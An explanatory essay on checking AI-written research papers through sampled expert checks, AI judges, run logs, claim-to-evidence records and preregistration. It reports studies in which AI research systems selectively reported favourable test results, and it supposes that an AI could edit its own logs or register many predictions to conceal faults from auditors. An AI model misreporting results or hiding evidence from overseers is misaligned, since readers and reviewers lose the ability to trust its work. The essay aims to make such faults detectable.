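Even when everything works, an AI judge may save only a modest amount of expert checking. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) showed that an AI judge no more accurate than the model it judges can at best help as much as doubling the number of expert verdicts. This limit probably matters most for papers by the newest AI systems, since there may be no stronger system to review them.

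### Should the AI choose what experts check?

AI verdicts can also help decide which claims experts check. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives rules for consulting an expensive rater more often where a cheap one is likely to be wrong. Every item has some chance of an expensive rating, and each of those ratings is weighted by the inverse of that chance. In a comparison of two chatbots, the method needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a given accuracy. However, the expensive rater in that test was another AI model, whose verdicts are probably easier to predict than a specialist's.

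Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) got less consistent results with human verdicts in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. One of their tests covered 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. An AI scored every answer for whether the evidence supported it, and the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by score. They compared two ways of dividing 250 human checks among the groups, either in proportion to group size or with more checks where the scores suggested that human verdicts would vary.

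The second way did better for 13 of the 19 systems. Its effect on the mean squared error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the AI rated the answers in the top group as almost certainly good, so that group got 5 human checks instead of 25, but people rejected 23% of its answers. An AI reviewer that overrates a well-written interpretation would steer experts away from it in the same way.

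Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a simpler method: sort items into groups by AI score, sample each group in proportion to its size, and take the weighted average of the human verdicts. With ten groups, adding the best possible linear correction of the kind used in prediction-powered inference reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Ten groups would be too many for 17 hard checks, but the institute could divide its hard claims into those the AI flags and those it passes.

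*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines both ideas by correcting the AI verdicts separately in each group. This helps most when the AI's accuracy differs between groups, which may well be true of causal explanations and claims of novelty.

### Finding the one fatal error

A random sample can show how often claims are wrong, but it is a poor way to find a particular error. If one of the 10,000 claims contains a fatal mistake, 87 random checks have less than a 1% chance of finding it. Even in a single paper with 100 claims, 20 random checks would miss it 80% of the time, so a clean spot check is weak evidence that a long document has no fatal mistake.

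Under the American standard, auditors examine every item for which they can't accept the risk of sampling, such as one large enough to distort the accounts by itself, and sample only from the rest. In the invented antibiotic paper, those items would be the four claims that the conclusion needs. Each would have a selection chance of 1, so it would represent only itself in the estimate.

Those four checks would take 100 units, at 25 units each. The institute could check the main claims of five such papers or estimate the error rate across all 100, but it can't do both. A doctor who wants to act on one paper needs its main claims checked, while a journal deciding whether to accept papers from a certain AI system needs the error rate.

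Errors found in a random sample can help checkers find others outside it. ISA 530 suggests that when several errors share a feature, auditors may identify all the items with that feature and test those too. If the institute found that the data in two papers was split at random instead of by hospital, it could have an AI agent search the code of the other 98 papers for the same mistake.

Sampling can also stop a bad batch without finding every error in it. In a PCAOB example, an auditor tests 60 items, finds no errors, and concludes that the error rate is probably below 5%, because a 5% error rate would produce a clean sample only about 5% of the time. If 20% of the hard claims are wrong, 60 random checks are almost certain to find some of the errors, though they would use 1,500 units.

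### Claims of unequal importance

A wrong page number counts as much as a wrong conclusion in an error rate. Auditors have the same problem with invoices of different sizes, and one solution is to draw individual pounds at random and examine the invoice that contains each one. An invoice for £10,000 is then a hundred times as likely to be selected as one for £100.

The institute could do this by weighting the claims by importance. If each of the four claims behind the antibiotic paper's conclusion had ten times the weight of each of the other 16, a random draw would select one of the four 71% of the time, compared with 20% if all claims had equal weight. The institute would then estimate the share of the paper's total weight that belongs to wrong claims.

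This works less well for claims than for invoices, because the weights are a matter of opinion. The institute should at least publish each group's error rate beside the overall figure. Readers would learn more from seeing that about 5% of easy claims and 20% of hard ones are wrong than from seeing only that 11% of all claims are wrong. The estimate for hard claims would be very rough, though, if it came from only 17 checks.

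### Experts who make mistakes

Everything so far assumes the experts' verdicts are right. Auditors call the risk of wrong verdicts *nonsampling risk*, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. The PCAOB believes good planning and supervision can make it negligible. That seems optimistic for research, where specialists may disagree about what an experiment means.

If the institute knows how often its experts err, it can correct for this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes such a correction for AI judges, whose accuracy researchers can measure on answers that people have also judged. For experts, the institute would need claims whose status it already knows, such as planted errors. The formula is

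true error rate = (share rejected − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the experts detect 70% of the wrong hard claims and reject 5% of the right ones. They would then reject 18% of hard claims on average, and the formula gives the share that are wrong as (18 − 5) / (70 − 5), or 20%.

With only 17 hard checks, correcting for the experts' mistakes isn't worthwhile. Those mistakes lower the overall estimate only from 11% to 10.2%, while the correction would raise the standard error from about 4 points to about 6. The correction becomes worthwhile in a larger audit, or if the experts miss most of the errors.

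A second opinion can also help, but the institute has to review a random sample of verdicts rather than only the rejections. Where specialists would still disagree after seeing each other's reasons, the institute should publish the share of claims each one rejects.

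## Can hard claims be made easier to check?

Better records can make some hard claims easy to check. In the institute's plan, a hard check uses 25 times as much of the budget as an easy one. If better records cut that to 5 times as much, the same 500 units would cover about 73 hard checks instead of 17, and the standard error would fall from 4.2 points to 2.2.

Records help most when a claim is hard to check only because the evidence is missing or scattered. With a log of every run, a reader can find out that an AI system ran 20 experiments and reported only the best one.

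### Reading the logs as well as the paper

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and AI-Scientist-v2, for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing performance measures, and reporting only the best results. They invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the models could not have seen it before.

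To test for selective reporting, they gave each system five versions of an experiment and let it choose the best. They then reversed the test scores, so the version with the worst training results had the best test result. Researchers aren't supposed to use test scores to choose between methods, so the choices should have stayed the same. But after the reversal, AI-Scientist-v2 chose the version with the worst training results in 49% of trials, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory did so in 10%, up from 1%. A reader who saw only the chosen version's good test score would have no reason to suspect this.

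Luo and colleagues then used an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for the faults. For each fault, they tested the auditor on 200 projects, half of which had that fault.

| Fault | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts from paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
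| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the auditor did about as well as random guessing. As *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) explains, an AI reviewer that sees only the text couldn't tell even if every reported ablation test were fabricated.

With logs and code, the auditor found 78% of the faults but also raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. If only 100 of 1,000 projects had a fault, it would flag about 348, of which about 78 would be faulty. The improvement may also be smaller for real faults, because leakage and misused measures were rare and the researchers planted them by hand. For leakage, they also edited the log to match.

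A stronger model alone doesn't remove the false alarms. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted this auditor to look for mismatches between reports and code, and ran it with GPT-5.4 on 96 AI-generated projects. It found all 28 projects with a mismatch, but their published rates imply that it flagged 94 of the 96. Their own auditor, ReAgent, lists a report's claims and then looks for the code behind each one. It flagged 39 projects, 23 of them correctly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older auditor, which was designed to find other faults.

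The closest later test comparing logs with papers had much more encouraging results. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) altered 25 of 50 claims from their AI system's final report to make the results look better. They scored auditors on finding the altered claims using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if an auditor finds most errors and raises few false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.27 with the report alone and 0.97 with the system's records, which link a summary of each step to its code and results.

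The auditor did less well with the records of two other systems, partly because the evidence was harder to find. The researchers had deleted one report's warning that the system had chosen and evaluated a model on the same data. All three audits missed the change, although the evidence was still in the files.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and the code, and 1 of their 21 findings matched a planted error. The other four also had the full records and an AI agent to search them, and 14 of their 33 findings matched. The groups were tiny, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of the records from that of the agent. In both experiments, the planted errors contradicted the records. Good records therefore make misreporting easier to find, but checking a paper against them wouldn't catch a badly designed experiment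 that was reported accurately.

### Recording the evidence during the work

A log lists what an AI system did, but often not why the system took a result as support for a claim. Rasheed and colleagues describe a report in which an early AI research system claimed to have made training more efficient. The aim had been to reduce computation. Accuracy had risen, but training took 18% longer and used 23% more computation. Outside evaluators spent hours going through code and logs to reconstruct what had happened.

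*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes recording, at minimum, every candidate result, its scores, the decision to keep or drop it, any human intervention, and links from each claim to its evidence. Keeping the dropped candidates on file makes selective reporting much easier to detect.

XCIENTIST, the Shanghai system, keeps two kinds of record for this purpose. Its *evidence graph* covers about 50,000 computer science papers and links each method to the datasets and rival methods that researchers tested it against. Entries keep the original passage, so a reader can check whether an earlier finding held only under certain conditions. Its *validation contracts* specify, before an experiment starts, the inputs, the permitted operations, the files to deliver and the tests to pass. One agent does the work, and another must inspect the files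 before the next stage begins.

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* gives an example from traffic forecasting. XCIENTIST, an AI system, had added a filter that was supposed to improve the forecasts. Removing the filter changed the average error by only 0.0019, out of about 1.6, so XCIENTIST replaced it. This test turned a vague claim that the filter helps into a comparison anyone could rerun. In another project, XCIENTIST raised a memory system's score from 0.306 to 0.391, but it had not tested every component separately, so nobody knows which changes helped.

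The first review in the developers' audit settled a much larger share of records for XCIENTIST than for the other systems, but the developers acknowledge that they did not measure how much the graph or the contracts contributed.

Before writing a paper, Google's ScientistOne tags every factual claim in its outline, not just the numbers, with a pointer to a log entry, a score, a reference or an ablation test. Software checks that the evidence exists and that scores match. An AI critic then looks for contradictions, exaggeration and unfair comparisons, and the system rewrites the outline until revisions stop improving it. After writing the paper, the system checks the claims again and corrects or deletes those without support.

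According to Meng and colleagues, it then removes the tags from the final paper. That makes the text easier to read, but a reader who has only the paper can no longer follow the links. Publishing the tagged version alongside the final paper would take little effort.

An auditor can also step in before the paper is finished. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads an agent's log while the agent works and tells it about problems. In 60 pairs of runs, this reduced the average number of integrity violations left at the end from 14.9 to 9.4. The true reduction may be smaller, because the same model, GLM-5.3, ran the monitor and did the first search for the final count. Violations that the model tends to overlook would be missed both times.

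### Checking that the test fits the claim

A perfect record can still document the wrong test. Eigner and colleagues propose a procedure for catching this, which they call a fidelity audit, together with rules for the tool runs that come before it:

1. Freeze the list of claims before any tool runs, so that nobody can replace a claim with an easier one.
2. If a claim has two readings, and one could be true while the other is false, test both separately.
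3. Write the artefact for each tool from the frozen claim, never from another tool's code, which might contain a misreading.
4. Translate each artefact literally back into words, such as "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only", and compare that with the claim.
5. Change one assumption, constant or piece of data at a time and rerun the check. If it still passes when it should fail, it never used that item.

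In the antibiotic paper, the fourth step would produce the sentence "the script splits the strains at random", which contradicts the claim about separate hospitals. For the fifth step, an auditor could shuffle the hospital labels. If the same strains still ended up in the test set, the script must have split the strains without using those labels.

A person makes the decisions at four points. Before the run, they state the claims and what would count as success. After the tools finish, they review the readings. After the audit, they decide for each mismatch whether to try again, accept it with a label, openly change the claim, or stop. At the end, they accept or reject the verdicts. "Undecided" is a permitted verdict because no program can always tell whether a translation is faithful.

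Eigner and colleagues tried the tool runs on the claim that the largest value of f(x) = x·e^(−x), for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The function rises until x = 1 and then falls, so its maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788 to five decimal places. The claim is therefore true only if 0.37 is meant as a rounded value.

| Reading | Wolfram Language | MATLAB | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum is exactly 0.37 | Refuted | Inconclusive | Refuted |
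| The maximum rounds to 0.37 | Proved | Inconclusive | Proved |

MATLAB found the value at x = 1 but couldn't prove that no other value is larger. An AI system free to choose how to read the claim could have picked the second reading and reported the claim as proved. Here the author has to say which reading was meant, and should print 1/e if it was the exact reading.

This example illustrates the procedure on simple mathematics but does not test it. The team did not run the audit stage on the example or measure how much human time the procedure takes. The procedure also has a narrower purpose than checking whether a study is sound, and would not reveal the confounding in the study of rapid tests.

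### Turning an explanation into predictions

Researchers can make an interpretation easier to check by writing down, before an experiment, what they expect to see if the interpretation is right. Suppose the only serious alternative to the antibiotic paper's pump explanation is that gene R thickens the cell wall and keeps the drug out, and that both explanations are equally likely at first.

| Prediction | Chance if gene R is a pump | Chance if it thickens the wall |
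|---|---|---|
| Resistant cells contain less of the drug | 90% | 90% |
| A chemical that blocks the pump makes them susceptible | 80% | 10% |

The first prediction would probably come true, but testing it wouldn't help us choose between the explanations. If the second comes true, the probability of the pump explanation rises from 50% to 89%, and if it fails, it drops to 18%. Someone still has to do the experiment, but specialists no longer have to argue about what the result means.

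Preregistering predictions prevents researchers from adjusting them to fit the results. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that preregistration lets reviewers distinguish real predictions from explanations invented afterwards, and notes that AI journals and conferences did not require it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar case for studies that use AI agents as participants, where researchers can also stop collecting data when the results suit them or switch to an outcome that worked.

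Registered predictions are harder to trust when the author is an AI system, because it could analyse a dataset in 100 ways before registering a prediction about it. It could also register 100 predictions and write a paper about one that came true. If each had a 5% chance of coming true by luck, about five would. Reviewers would therefore need a log of when the system first opened the data and a list of every prediction it registered.

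### Does the easier claim replace the one that mattered?

Making a claim easier to check can also make it weaker. To support a claim of novelty, an AI system can record which databases it searched and with which terms, so that anyone can confirm that the search found no earlier report of gene R's role. But this doesn't show that nobody has reported it, since an older paper may use another name for the gene. Similarly, "a pump-blocking drug will enter a clinical trial by 2032" is easier to judge than "the finding opens a route to new treatments", but a drug that enters a trial may still fail.

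If auditors replace the original claim with the easier one, the paper's verification coverage rises even though nobody has checked the claim readers care about. Auditors should list both claims and count the original as unchecked until a specialist has judged how far the easier one supports it. Systems that delete every claim they can't support with a file also risk writing papers with little interpretation. Those papers would be more accurate, but perhaps less useful to a scientist looking for ideas.

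Another objection is that the same AI may write both the claim and the check. Eigner and colleagues admit that their own tools have this problem. One AI wrote every artefact and every translation back into words, so it could have made the same misreading three times. *ARIS* (2026) describes a system in which a different model looks for reported numbers that match no output file, or conclusions that go beyond the data tested. The second model's verdicts don't stop the work, though later stages take them into account. Using a second model is sensible, but both models can miss the same errors, so people should still repeat a random sample of the checks.

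Luo and colleagues edited logs to plant a fault, and an AI system that can edit its own log could do so to hide one. It would be safer if the computer that runs the experiments wrote the log and the AI system could not change it.

### Who should pay for the checking?

The remaining objection is that good records take work. Ma argues that authors should do more of that work. Writing a plausible paper used to take enough time and expertise to keep out a lot of bad work. AI has removed much of that barrier, but every reader who wants to check a paper still has to work out which evidence supports which claim.

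Ma proposes that authors publish a *blueprint* with each paper. This is a diagram of the paper's claims, evidence and assumptions, with arrows showing which ones support or contradict others. The diagram also shows when a conclusion needs several premises together, as the antibiotic paper's does. A reviewer can attach an objection to a single claim, and software can flag any claim that the author has marked as supported but that has no supporting arrow pointing to it.

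If a blueprint takes the author eight hours and saves each careful reader two, four such readers together save as much time as the author spent. These numbers are invented, and Ma calls the benefit a hypothesis that researchers haven't fully tested. Ma also concedes that authors can hide the hardest step inside one vague entry, that the format doesn't suit every field, and that journals might demand more of authors without saving reviewers much time.

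Ma expects AI agents to do much of the work of building blueprints, which makes the proposal more practical but also lets a company that sells fake papers add a convincing blueprint to each one for almost nothing. Ma answers that inconsistencies are easier to spot in a blueprint than in prose. That probably makes fakes easier to catch, but it doesn't make them much more expensive to produce.

Requiring evidence would put more pressure on authors. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Many projects would currently fail a strict version of this rule. Shen and colleagues could not audit 92 of 188 AI-generated projects, mostly because datasets or trained models were unavailable. Some authors have good reasons to withhold data, such as patient privacy, so a journal might let an independent auditor inspect the data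 instead.

Rasheed and colleagues say that checking a paper should take far less effort than producing it. That standard becomes harder to meet as AI makes papers cheaper to produce. If a system writes a paper for $20 and a specialist charges $120 an hour, ten minutes of checking costs as much as the paper. It makes more sense to compare the cost of a check with the harm an error could do.

These records don't make laboratory experiments cheaper. Repeating an experiment in the cancer project cost about $53,000, and few journals could afford even one at that price. But a journal that received 1,000 AI-written papers and charged $1,000 for each could pay to repeat about 19 randomly chosen findings. The fee would also discourage mass submissions, though it would be hardest on researchers without funding.
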